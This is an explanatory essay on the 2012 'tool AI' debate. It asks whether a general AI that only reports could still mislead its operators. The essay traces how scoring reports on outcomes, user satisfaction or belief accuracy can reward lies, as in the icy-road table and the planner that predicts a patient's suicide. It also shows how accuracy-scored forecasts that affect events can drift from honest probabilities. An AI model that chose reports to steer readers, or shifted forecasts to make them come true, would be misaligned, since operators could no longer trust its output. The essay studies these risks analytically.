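# Could a general AI that only reports, and never acts, be transparent without incentives to mislead its operators?

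## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Tool AI is a proposed form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. It would calculate and report, and people would do everything else. Suppose a hospital manager asks one how to shorten emergency department waits. It gives her a plan (move two nurses from the morning shift to the evening), a reason (most patients arrive after five o'clock) and a forecast (the average wait will fall from 95 minutes to 70 within a month). The system does nothing further. The manager can ask about alternatives, and she decides what to do.

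*Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI, Karnofsky argued that the operators of an AGI run this way could see its reasoning and predictions "without any reason to fear being purposefully misled". Critics replied within weeks that people act on what they read, so a report can change the world too, and what shapes the report matters a great deal.

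### Tool mode, agent mode and oracles

Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. In the hospital, they might calculate which rota gives the shortest average wait. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, the outcomes likely along the way and other actions that scored well. The agent executes the best action. A system running in tool mode calculates and reports to people but executes nothing itself, while in agent mode it carries out the actions it selects. The operators are the people who run the system, read its output and decide what to do. The report step is the part of the system that turns its internal calculation into something they can read.

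The same system can often run as a tool or as an agent. Karnofsky gives the example of Watson, IBM's question-answering program, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily display its top candidates with a score for each, without speaking any. A participant in the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* generalized that if software can separate making a plan from both displaying it and executing it, a programmer can turn a tool into an agent, or an agent into a tool, by swapping the display and execute instructions. An objection in the same thread is that planning and acting aren't completely separate. This is reasonable, because a planner that must first gather data has to act a little in order to plan.

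The swap also shows how little we learn about a system from the word "tool". The mode describes what operators let a system do with its results. The system can reach those results in exactly the same way in both modes, and the same influences can have shaped how it reports them.

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. The definition follows Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Writers have disagreed over whether an oracle has goals. Karnofsky took the oracles under discussion in 2012 to be agents in a box, with a drive that their makers hoped either to contain or to design well. He distinguished them from his tool, which has no drive. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* includes both oracles whose goal is to supply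 the information people ask for and question-answerers and predictors that have no goals. This wider sense is more useful because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. The main difference between an oracle and a system in tool mode is that an oracle has no agent mode to switch on.

People use the leading AI systems of late 2026 both to answer questions and to carry out tasks, but mostly for conversation, where a chat assistant answers and the person decides what to do with the answer. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users at the end of September, about 3% of ChatGPT's figure. That month OpenAI also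 launched "dots", personal agents that run all the time and start work unprompted. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes how they can book reservations and order groceries from their own virtual computer.

One product can both report and act. A dot reports when it flags a changed appointment and acts when it places an order, although the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat. Karnofsky's claim concerns the reporting, meaning output that a person reads and may or may not act on.

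### Three things called transparency

The claim is that the AI would give a transparent view of "reasoning and predictions". That could mean at least three things, and a system can offer one without the others.

Operators have access to the computation if they can inspect the steps and numbers behind an output, though they may not understand them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), written on behalf of the Singularity Institute, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula has rated. Operators can inspect this tree, but no person could read it all.

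A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), another early reply to Karnofsky, distinguished understanding a method from understanding what it has learned. People understand how and why a classic statistical spam filter works, even though the individual numbers inside it mean little to them. Another reader replied that nearly everything else in use was more opaque. The large language models behind today's chat assistants are far more opaque. Engineers know the procedure that produced them and can print out all of their billions of numbers, but they can't simply read off why a model produced a given sentence.

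An explanation written for people is separate from the computation it describes. The report step has to turn Deep Blue's search tree, or the language model's numbers, into a page of prose, so most of the material has to be left out. Armstrong thought nearly the whole problem of tool AI lay in this summary. An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the answer, and a reader can't establish that from the explanation alone. For example, "Most patients arrive after five o'clock" might be true and convincing but have played no part in the calculation. The chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, may be unfaithful in the same way.

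People can check some forecasts against events without looking inside the system. A month after changing the rota, the manager can look at the records and see whether the average wait was 70 minutes or 88. This is the most reliable kind of transparency where it is available, but the check comes after the decision. It also covers only the plan she chose, since nobody will see what the waits would have been under the rotas she rejected. And some forecasts are hard to test without acting on them. Yudkowsky imagines a planner that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when people have no way to verify that the protein will fold as the planner predicts. They could make the protein and see, but then they would be carrying out part of the plan on trust.

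### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

Karnofsky accepted that a tool might "misinterpret" a question and so rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery in how it displays its results. Frequent errors alone would therefore not refute his claim, and testing it requires distinguishing between different kinds of bad report.

An honest error occurs when the system reports what it computed, but the computation is wrong. The 70-minute forecast would be an honest error if the system had based it on last year's records, which predate the closure of a nearby clinic.

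Now suppose the calculation gave 90 minutes but the report gives 70. If a person did this, it would be a lie, which usually means saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Whether software has beliefs or intentions is a hard question, but an operator doesn't have to answer it to see that the calculation and the report differ.

A report can also mislead with true statements. Suppose the average wait really will fall to 70, because more patients with minor injuries will give up and go home, which removes their long waits from the records. If the report omits this reason, every sentence in it is still true, but the manager will wrongly believe that her department will treat people faster.

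She ends up with a false belief in each case, but the same check won't catch them all. Comparing the report with the next month's records would reveal both the honest error and the lie, but not which was which. Comparing it with the internal calculation would tell those two apart, provided someone can read the calculation. Neither comparison would catch the misleading truth, because detecting it requires knowing what the report left out.

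### Incentives without motives

Karnofsky trusts a tool's report largely because a tool wants nothing and so has no motive to deceive. But software can produce misleading output without a motive. For example, a news site's software might test two headlines on the first thousand visitors and keep whichever draws more clicks, even if that headline is exaggerated.

The clicks here are a selection signal, the general name for whatever determines which outputs or trained models are kept. It can be a score, a reward, a loss or a fixed rule. An incentive to mislead exists when an output that gives readers false beliefs scores better on the selection signal than an accurate one. Armstrong gave an AGI example in which a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree it was good. Depending on what counts as agreement, a plan to kill everyone could then rank first under the summary "cure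 all humans", even if the AI has no preferences of its own.

In present systems much of the selection happens during training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers. A toy case shows how it goes. Imagine a model with one adjustable number, *w*, which predicts a patient's wait in minutes by multiplying *w* by the number of people ahead in the queue. The records show that a patient with 10 people ahead waited 50 minutes. With *w* at 3, the model predicts 30. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and a common choice is the square of the miss:

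(3 × 10 − 50)² = 400

Training moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss, taking smaller steps as the slope of the loss flattens. Moving *w* from 4 to 4.5 raises the prediction from 40 to 45 and cuts the loss from 100 to 25. If the other records follow the same pattern, *w* settles close to 5. The same principle applies to a large language model, but it has billions of such numbers, and its first round of training scores it on predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing.

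Training on a reward does not require a known right answer. The model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the hospital now has the model write a message to each arriving patient, and a tablet at the entrance asks for a rating of the message. "About fifty minutes" gets two stars on average, and "about half an hour" gets four. Training on the ratings pushes the model towards half an hour, even though nobody at the hospital asked for a falsehood and training on the records would push it back to fifty minutes. Chat assistants commonly go through a related but more elaborate procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer.

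If the tablet were moved to the exit, patients would rate the message after waiting the fifty minutes, and the cheerful version would probably do worse. The model and the patients would be the same, but the patients would now know how long the wait was, and that may be enough to reverse the incentive.

### Three questions for any system that only reports

The output may be selected by training, by a rule that ranks options while the system runs, or by both. In the hospital, it was selected first by the records and then by the stars, and that change mattered more than anything about the model itself.

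That selection depends on how readers respond only if the signal runs through them, by way of their approval, their decisions or the events those decisions cause. An output can then score well because of its effect on readers. If the signal only compares the output with records that already exist, readers' beliefs cannot change the score. A comment under Armstrong's essay applies the same distinction to the quantity that a tool maximises. If that quantity reflects how operators would respond to seeing a plan, the consequences of showing the plan count. The comment adds that leaving out their response may avoid this, but makes a good plan harder to define, because expected consequences are the natural measure of one.

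Readers might be able to check the output by inspecting the computation, by testing an explanation against it, or by waiting to see whether events match the output. A check protects the reader who makes it. A check made before the output is rated also changes the selection signal, as it did for the patients at the exit.

Karnofsky's claim is strongest where selection ignores readers and weakest where selection depends on readers who can't check the reports. Even in the weakest case, an incentive to mislead means only that a falsehood would score better than the truth. Training may never come across that falsehood, so someone has to examine a particular system's reports to find out whether it has learned to mislead.

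## A route planner scaled up to general intelligence

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for a safe AGI. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and draws the best one on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. In a part of his 2012 essay reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that Google Maps would gain nothing by tricking the driver because it isn't trying to maximise anything. He thought Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka worked in essentially the same way, and that people should expect an AGI to do so too unless somebody could explain why it couldn't.

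Karnofsky had already raised the idea a year earlier, in May 2011, with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. They talked by phone and then argued by email for six weeks. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the published exchange, including a short program in which Karnofsky showed how a "Google Maps AGI" might work.

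### Finding the best action without wanting it

Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action and then summarises the calculation, whereas an agent would carry out the action. His argument depends on calculation being separable from action, so that a programmer can insert a display instruction where the calculation ends. He thought nearly all modern software allowed this. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, the two steps would be separable in an AGI too.

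Karnofsky then made a stronger claim, that neither step includes an instruction to maximise anything. The first step identifies the action that would score highest, which is different from trying to bring about a high score. A program that searches a database for the tallest building in Chicago doesn't try to make buildings taller. Karnofsky called it "a category error" to describe such a program as "wanting" something, and he saw no reason to expect its summary to deceive.

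Yudkowsky had rejected a similar idea in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay that Karnofsky quotes. In the essay, someone asks why an AI can't simply answer questions without having any goals, and Yudkowsky replies that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what knowledge to acquire and pick an answer from the space of all possible responses, very few of which are any good. Karnofsky found this vague and complained that it ignored all the software that already does powerful searches in tool mode.

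Each of them was partly right. A search for good answers needs a criterion, but that criterion may concern only the answers. Google Maps ranks short routes above long ones, and that gives it no incentive to influence what the driver believes. The problem is Karnofsky's second step, which calls for a summary in "a user-friendly manner". Something has to determine which summaries count as user-friendly, and Karnofsky didn't say what that would be for an AGI.

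### The program, line by line

Suppose a driver called Ana asks the Google Maps AGI for the fastest way to the airport. The program that Karnofsky sent Tallinn would handle her request like this:

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns her request into a scoring formula. Here the formula is minutes of driving, and fewer is better. Karnofsky supposed that a human-quality grasp of what speakers want would be enough for this line.
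2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop, which takes actions one at a time from a fixed list. In this case each action is a route.
3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what would follow from the action, using a fixed dataset too large for any person to process.
4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome)` applies the formula from the first line to the predicted outcome.
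5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it, together with its action, as the new leader.
6. `report($leading_action)` runs when the loop has finished. It hands the winner to an interface like the one in Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

No step in the loop acts on the world. Karnofsky also used the fixed dataset to answer people who objected that a planner must act to gather information. If more data would help, the program can display what to collect and why, and people can collect it.

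He asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him. He thought only the prediction function had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do in 2011, and he pictured it making predictions from data the way humans do, but on better hardware. Tallinn agreed that the prediction function was the worrying one. Neither of them closely examined the last line, which matters most for honesty.

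### Tallinn's objections

Tallinn argued that it is hard to define a class of AIs that don't maximise anything. Nearly every AI system contains parts that maximise something, and an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. It could pursue that goal by finding the answer that fits the world, or by giving an answer that changes the world to fit, as a forecast of a bank run may do by causing one.

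Karnofsky replied that people from the Singularity Institute had often made this argument to him, and that it had never made sense except for programs built to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. This is a fair defence of his six lines, because the loop scores routes by Ana's formula and no line rewards the program for turning out to be right. Tallinn's worry applies to systems that are trained or scored on being right, and people have built most predictors that way since.

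His other main objection doesn't depend on the oracle having hidden goals. Anyone could attach what he called a "master" program, which repeatedly queries the oracle about what to do and then does it. In his example, the program keeps requesting the best packets of data to send across the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky accepted that attaching such a program would probably be trivial. He had already called the reporting program "an enormously dangerous entity" even without one, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. He did think that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though some companies have found the idea tempting enough to make self-driving cars.

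The master program is a good argument that even a completely candid tool could be very dangerous to leave unsecured, but it gives no reason to think that tools mislead. The program depends on their accuracy, since it would soon fail if it acted on false answers about the atmosphere.

Late in the exchange, Tallinn described the prediction function as "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. They had defined the system as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, and he asked how anyone could know that producing a prediction would have no side effects. He suggested that designers of oracles test their designs by asking what the system would do with a really hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever halt, and explaining what would stop it from seizing more computers to work on the answer. Karnofsky answered that comparing actions requires a way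 to estimate their consequences without performing them. He said people do this all the time, and he didn't see at what point a formula that turns data into a prediction could interfere with anything.

Tallinn finally tried to state Karnofsky's position as a probability: a chance of 99% or more that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, have no side effects, and not be used to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn himself put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the statement wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for the time being. Tallinn's list of side effects included "giving manipulative answers", but the two never discussed what would cause such answers.

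### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky examines the same program and finds four components he calls "magical", meaning that nobody has described how they work. They are its grasp of what the user wants, its world model for predicting consequences, its planning method, and the function that explains the result.

Yudkowsky singles out planning because no computer could check every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. He would start with A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance still to go. If that proved too slow, he would switch to a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. The displayed result would then depend on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the user's formula.

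The gap grows with the difficulty of the problem. Anybody can check whether a list of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing a new method for computers to run. A planner that could match them would have to do original research and write its own code, which is very different from running human intuition on faster hardware. This weakens Karnofsky's picture of the prediction function, but it doesn't show that the planner would deceive anyone.

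Deception could enter through the fourth component. Deep Blue's search tree is too large to read, and nobody can verify by reasoning that the planner's cancer-curing protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky supposes that after taking a dozen answers on faith, operators will want to add a requirement that plans be understandable. He then simplifies an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur to show how such a requirement could go wrong.

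A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The planner replies that there isn't one, that he will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will respond by ending his life, which would eliminate the disease at no treatment cost and make the forecast of his death come true.

Yudkowsky presents this as the result of scoring a planner on the accuracy of the predictions it explains to people. But the example also scores the outcome, because it counts a certain cure at zero cost. The same report gets the highest score on both measures, so an operator who added an accuracy requirement to an outcome score would still get that report. The only false word in it is "unavoidably", because the patient might have lived if he had never read the report, though no later record could show this.

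Some readers found stories of this sort too silly to worry about. A commenter under the same post argued that any system able to process language must already pick out sensible readings of a request. Asked how to cure cancer, it has to rule out the reading in which "cure" means to harden like glue, and presumably it would also rule out killing the patient. Modern chat assistants largely support this argument, since they are good at working out what people mean. But a planner might represent the patient's meaning perfectly well and still rank its reports by a formula that leaves that meaning out.

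### Four rules for choosing what Ana reads

To see where the incentive comes from, go back to Ana, who has an hour before her gate closes. The loop has finished, and a pass over the hills has won with a time of 40 minutes. The coast road takes 55. Two kilometres of the pass are icy, and Ana avoids any road that she knows to be icy because her car has summer tyres. The planner has data on the ice and on her habits but none on the tyres. Suppose there are four reports it could display, and that it predicts the following results:

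| Report | What Ana does | Error in the arrival she expects | Driving time | Her rating on reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Pass: 40 minutes, icy. Coast road: 55 minutes." | Takes the coast road | 6 minutes | 55 minutes | 3 stars |
| B. "Pass: 40 minutes, clear. Coast road: 55 minutes." | Takes the pass | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 stars |
| C. "Coast road: 35 minutes, clear." | Takes the coast road | 20 minutes | 55 minutes | 5 stars |
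| D. "You will miss your flight by either road." | Stays at home | None | Never arrives | 1 star |

With a fixed display, the program fills in a template with the roads, the times and any hazards on record. It displays report A regardless of what Ana will do next. It doesn't choose A over B, C and D, because it never writes or scores them. Karnofsky proposed this design in a comment under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. In his proposal, one fixed algorithm would print the plan and another would answer questions about it, and neither would be driven by a utility function.

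The second rule scores the accuracy of the user's beliefs. It is the most appealing rule when stated in plain English, because it seems to require only that the planner inform her. In Yudkowsky's more formal version, the planner models both the user and the world, predicts how well her beliefs will match reality, and chooses its explanation accordingly. D scores highest in the table because Ana expects to miss her flight, stays at home and misses it. If the programmers rule out D, the highest score goes to B, in which the planner lies about the ice but sends her along the road with more predictable traffic. The programmers could also score her beliefs about the hazards and about the trips she doesn't take. B and D would then score badly, but part of the score would depend on the planner's own account of roads that nobody drove.

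If the planner scores reports by how good the outcome is, meaning how soon Ana arrives, B gets the highest score. Yudkowsky also warned of this case, in which a false report leads the user to whatever the AI counts as good. The lie is especially harmful here because the planner's formula is incomplete. Ana knows something about her tyres that the planner doesn't, and an honest report would have let her use that knowledge. Karnofsky was counting on people to catch such mistakes, but under this rule a report scores better when it keeps them from doing so.

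If the planner chooses by user satisfaction, it picks C, the coast road, which delights Ana until she checks the time. Yudkowsky points out that, in the extreme case, a planner measured by how happy the human is comes under pressure to convince people to take drugs.

The last three rules all contain an incentive to mislead, and none of them requires the planner to want anything. A few lines of code could implement each rule by comparing four numbers and keeping the best. Karnofsky's point about category errors can therefore be correct and the planner can still mislead Ana, because that depends on which column the code reads.

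The table also supports Karnofsky, because the rule he proposed is the one that passes. Another commenter defended him by comparing a tool to an image classifier. A person supplies a picture and the program returns a label, and the computation in between doesn't involve the person. An AGI that makes predictions might work the same way. If so, Yudkowsky refuted three designs that Karnofsky hadn't proposed.

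Ana's reactions can still affect which route the planner displays. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asks whether the prediction function predicts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it. On the first reading, the pass scores 40 minutes. On the second, the planner predicts that Ana will see the word "icy" and take the coast road, so displaying the pass scores 55. A forest track that takes 45 minutes and crosses a deep ford would then rank first, provided the template has no field that would warn her about the ford. The display's format is still fixed and everything on it is true, but Ana's predicted reaction has determined which route it shows. Programmers who want the protection of a fixed display must therefore also write the loop so that it scores each action as if someone had carried it out.

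A planner that only reports can still favor plans that bring people back to it for more advice. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong points out that most plans would go better with the AI overseeing them, so these plans will tend to score well. He writes that the AI may have no preferences, but its plans will favor some ways of using it over others. This bias involves no false statements, and a display that lists each plan's further consultations would reveal it.

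### What a fixed display costs

Drawing a line on a map works because human designers have already worked out how to communicate a route. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply said that explaining routes is specific to one domain and quite simple. A general planner also has to present drug designs, tax reforms and bridge repairs, and nobody can write a good template in advance for every kind of answer. The system would have to work out for itself that a map is useful to a driver. To do that, it needs a definition of "useful", and a poor definition brings back the problems in the last three columns of the table.

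Yudkowsky replied that the fixed printer is "not unthinkable" but would at least be hard. His example is a pair of plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every action has too many consequences for anyone to read them all, so something has to choose whether the display mentions the music. Choosing well depends on knowing what people care about.

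Karnofsky had tried to make the debate more precise by applying his method to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. Operators would use an approximation of AIXI to compute a plan, print it in readable form, question the program about the consequences, and adjust the goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI adds up the predictions of a vast number of programs. One might represent the world as atoms and another as quantum fields, and nobody would know what any of their parts represented. A third participant thought this too pessimistic, since people can study a program's internals or ask AIXI for samples of the futures it predicts.

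Karnofsky wasn't attached to AIXI, and he turned to ordinary software for an example. He couldn't have understood a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but he could get the information he needed from the map. Yudkowsky offered the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning system blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good interfaces for finding this out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky gave any evidence about those interfaces.

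AI since then has resembled the Netflix winner much more than a road map. A fixed display of a large language model's calculation would be pages of numbers. People instead read the model's prose, which it produces by the same opaque process as everything else, after training that favoured some ways of writing over others. A modern assistant therefore has no simple printing step for a programmer to inspect. Anyone can still keep Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing by withholding the AI's permission to act, but calculating and reporting are mostly no longer separate.

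### Tools, oracles and strong searches

Karnofsky contrasted his tool with an oracle that has a drive, partly because of how he read *Thinking inside the box*, whose definition of an oracle doesn't mention drives. He had been less strict in 2011, when he told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle. Yudkowsky called it a "planning Oracle". By 2014 the question of what to call it was close to settled. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book of that year, Bostrom accepts that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it.

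The more serious disagreement is about whether leaving out the goal matters much once a search is powerful enough. A participant in the next instalment, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, takes Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools will resemble agents in the ways that cause trouble. Suppose the hospital manager has a planner search for the rota with the shortest recorded average wait. A weak search moves two nurses to the evening, but a stronger one might turn up a rota that leaves the reception desk empty until noon, so that the morning's patients never enter the records. The planner would rank that rota first without any desire to cheat, because it fits the formula better than anything the manager had in mind.

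She would probably spot the empty desk on a one-page rota but miss it in a 400-page plan for the whole region. The formula doesn't count the empty desk as a problem, so nothing would prompt the program to point it out. The error is honest in the sense that the program calculated exactly what it was told to and reported the result, but the plan is still a bad one to give to people who trust the summary.

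Another participant replied that tools seem safer because they are much more transparent. Someone who runs a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for solutions satisfying a list of conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge during the search. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that transparency can instead favor agents. A well-designed agent, he says, keeps its values apart from its beliefs, so people know where to inspect the criteria by which it will judge any plan. That is a real advantage over a tool whose criteria are scattered through its code, but the criteria in Karnofsky's program are also easy to find. Its first line builds the scoring formula, which a cautious operator could have displayed before the search begins.

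### Whether people would leave a tool alone

Some critics accepted that a tool could be honest but doubted that it would stay a tool. Karnofsky had predicted that AGI, like other software, would make suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied with examples of software that acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Consulting a person takes time, and often the advice isn't worth the wait.

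A comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* uses military drones to illustrate how much a human operator can slow a system down. Suppose a drone system takes 100 seconds to spot something and respond, and the human operator accounts for 10 of them. An infinitely fast machine would still leave those 10 seconds, and the only way to shorten the cycle further is to remove the operator. The commenter proposed waiting a decade to see whether drones were killing people autonomously. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, later gave the argument its best-known form in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He added that systems that choose their own actions, including what data to gather, will learn better than systems that don't.

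Some people had argued to Karnofsky that a race for power would lead to agents. He had told Tallinn that developers were unlikely to set an AGI loose on the world, and in 2012 he wrote that, even if the argument was right, the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Products such as OpenAI's dots have moved in the direction the argument predicts, but far more people still use ChatGPT than the company's agents, so the pressure to hand over control hasn't made reporting obsolete. None of this affects whether a report is truthful while a person is still reading it.

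A later version of the tool idea tried to avoid the problem by giving up generality. According to the Slate Star Codex post *Book Review* (2019), Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* predicts many separate services that turn inputs into outputs and have no goals of their own. The review's example is Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, separate AIs that it says nobody has a reason to combine. Narrow services would suit a fixed display well, since each could have its own template. But the leading developers went on to build single models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, which brought back the need to explain any subject to any user.

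Karnofsky also changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He could change his mind about how much danger there was without deciding that a fixed display would deceive anyone.

His claim about honesty holds for a planner whose loop leaves out the effect of its own display and whose answers fit a form written beforehand by people. Many useful questions, including the hospital's rota, can be answered this way. He didn't show that an AGI could answer its hardest questions in such a form, and those questions were the reason to build it. Yudkowsky showed that several natural ways of choosing a readable report would reward false ones. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by having a human approve an AI's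 suggestions.

Operators could combine the two kinds of report. The regional health plan might come with a fixed table of cost, predicted deaths and staffing by hour, printed straight from the calculation, next to a prose explanation written for the manager. She could catch any claim in the prose that the table contradicted. For anything the table leaves out, she would have to rely on whatever had selected the prose.

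## A forecaster scored on accuracy whose forecasts change events

A table of predicted costs and deaths, like the one in the health plan, has an advantage over prose because people can check each forecast against what happens. They can then keep the system whose forecasts are most accurate, without having to judge whether a report sounds convincing. This works well for the weather, which forecasts don't affect. It can fail when people respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome.

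### Why squared error favours the true probability

A 30% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains, so scoring it takes a formula. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, counts rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and squares the difference between the outcome and the forecast. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster who announces 0.3 loses 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. If she believes that the chance of rain is 0.3, she expects to lose

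0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

She would expect to lose 0.25 by announcing 0.5, and 0.30 by announcing 0. Nothing beats her honest 0.3.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she actually believes, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from stating any other. One strictly proper rule scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train large language models on a loss that is this rule with its sign reversed.

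If the forecaster announces p and the true probability is q, her expected Brier loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The error, (p − q)², measures how far the announcement is from the truth. The rest, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the event is as likely as not, and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error. But Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that a forecaster who can affect events may also improve her score by steering people towards the more predictable ones. They quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in 1956 ruled this out by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

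### A bank run that depends on the forecast

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run this month. The gloomier the forecast, the more depositors withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the run happens with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A forecast of zero leaves a 20% chance of a run, and a forecast of certainty raises it to 80%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the probability it produces, so it is the only fixed point of f. This is the natural standard of honesty here, because a well-informed forecaster would still believe the forecast after publishing it.

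| Announced probability | True probability once published | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at the honest forecast, p = 0.5, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1. Announcing 0 adds an error of 0.04, but it calms depositors and so removes 0.09 of unpredictability. Announcing 1 frightens them and gets the same score, since the score gives no weight to the bank's survival.

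If the newspaper published forecasts for enough similar banks, its records would show runs at a fifth of the banks where the AI had announced 0. But they wouldn't show what would have happened at those banks if the AI had announced 0.5, so the AI's influence would be much harder to detect than its error.

The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose the run happens with probability 0.2 + 0.3p instead. The honest forecast is about 29%, with an expected loss of 0.204. The best-scoring forecast is 12.5%, with an expected loss of 0.194, but publishing it makes the true probability nearly 24%.

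Forecasts that change the probability of what they predict are called performative predictions. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts that affect how consumers behave and mortality forecasts that affect how much healthcare people use. Its worst case, taken from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), is that a dead person is far easier to predict than a live one. The planner's forecast to the sick patient raised the same problem, but here the score is an ordinary measure of accuracy that forecasters have used for decades.

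### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect events, no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best. For any such rule and any forecast short of certainty, there is a possible relationship between forecasts and events for which that forecast is the only honest one, yet another forecast scores better. This is true even if moving the forecast by one percentage point always moves the event's probability by less than one point. For smooth relationships picked at random, under fairly mild conditions, there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is also honest.

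They also prove a limit on the dishonesty. Let L be the steepest slope of f, which is the most the event's probability can move per point of change in the forecast. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most L times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the first bank example L is 0.6, so the gap can't exceed 0.3, and it is 0.2. In the milder example the limit is 0.3 × 0.375, or 0.1125, which is exactly the gap between 12.5% and 23.75%. When forecasts barely affect an event, as is the case for most everyday forecasts, the best-scoring one can be only slightly dishonest.

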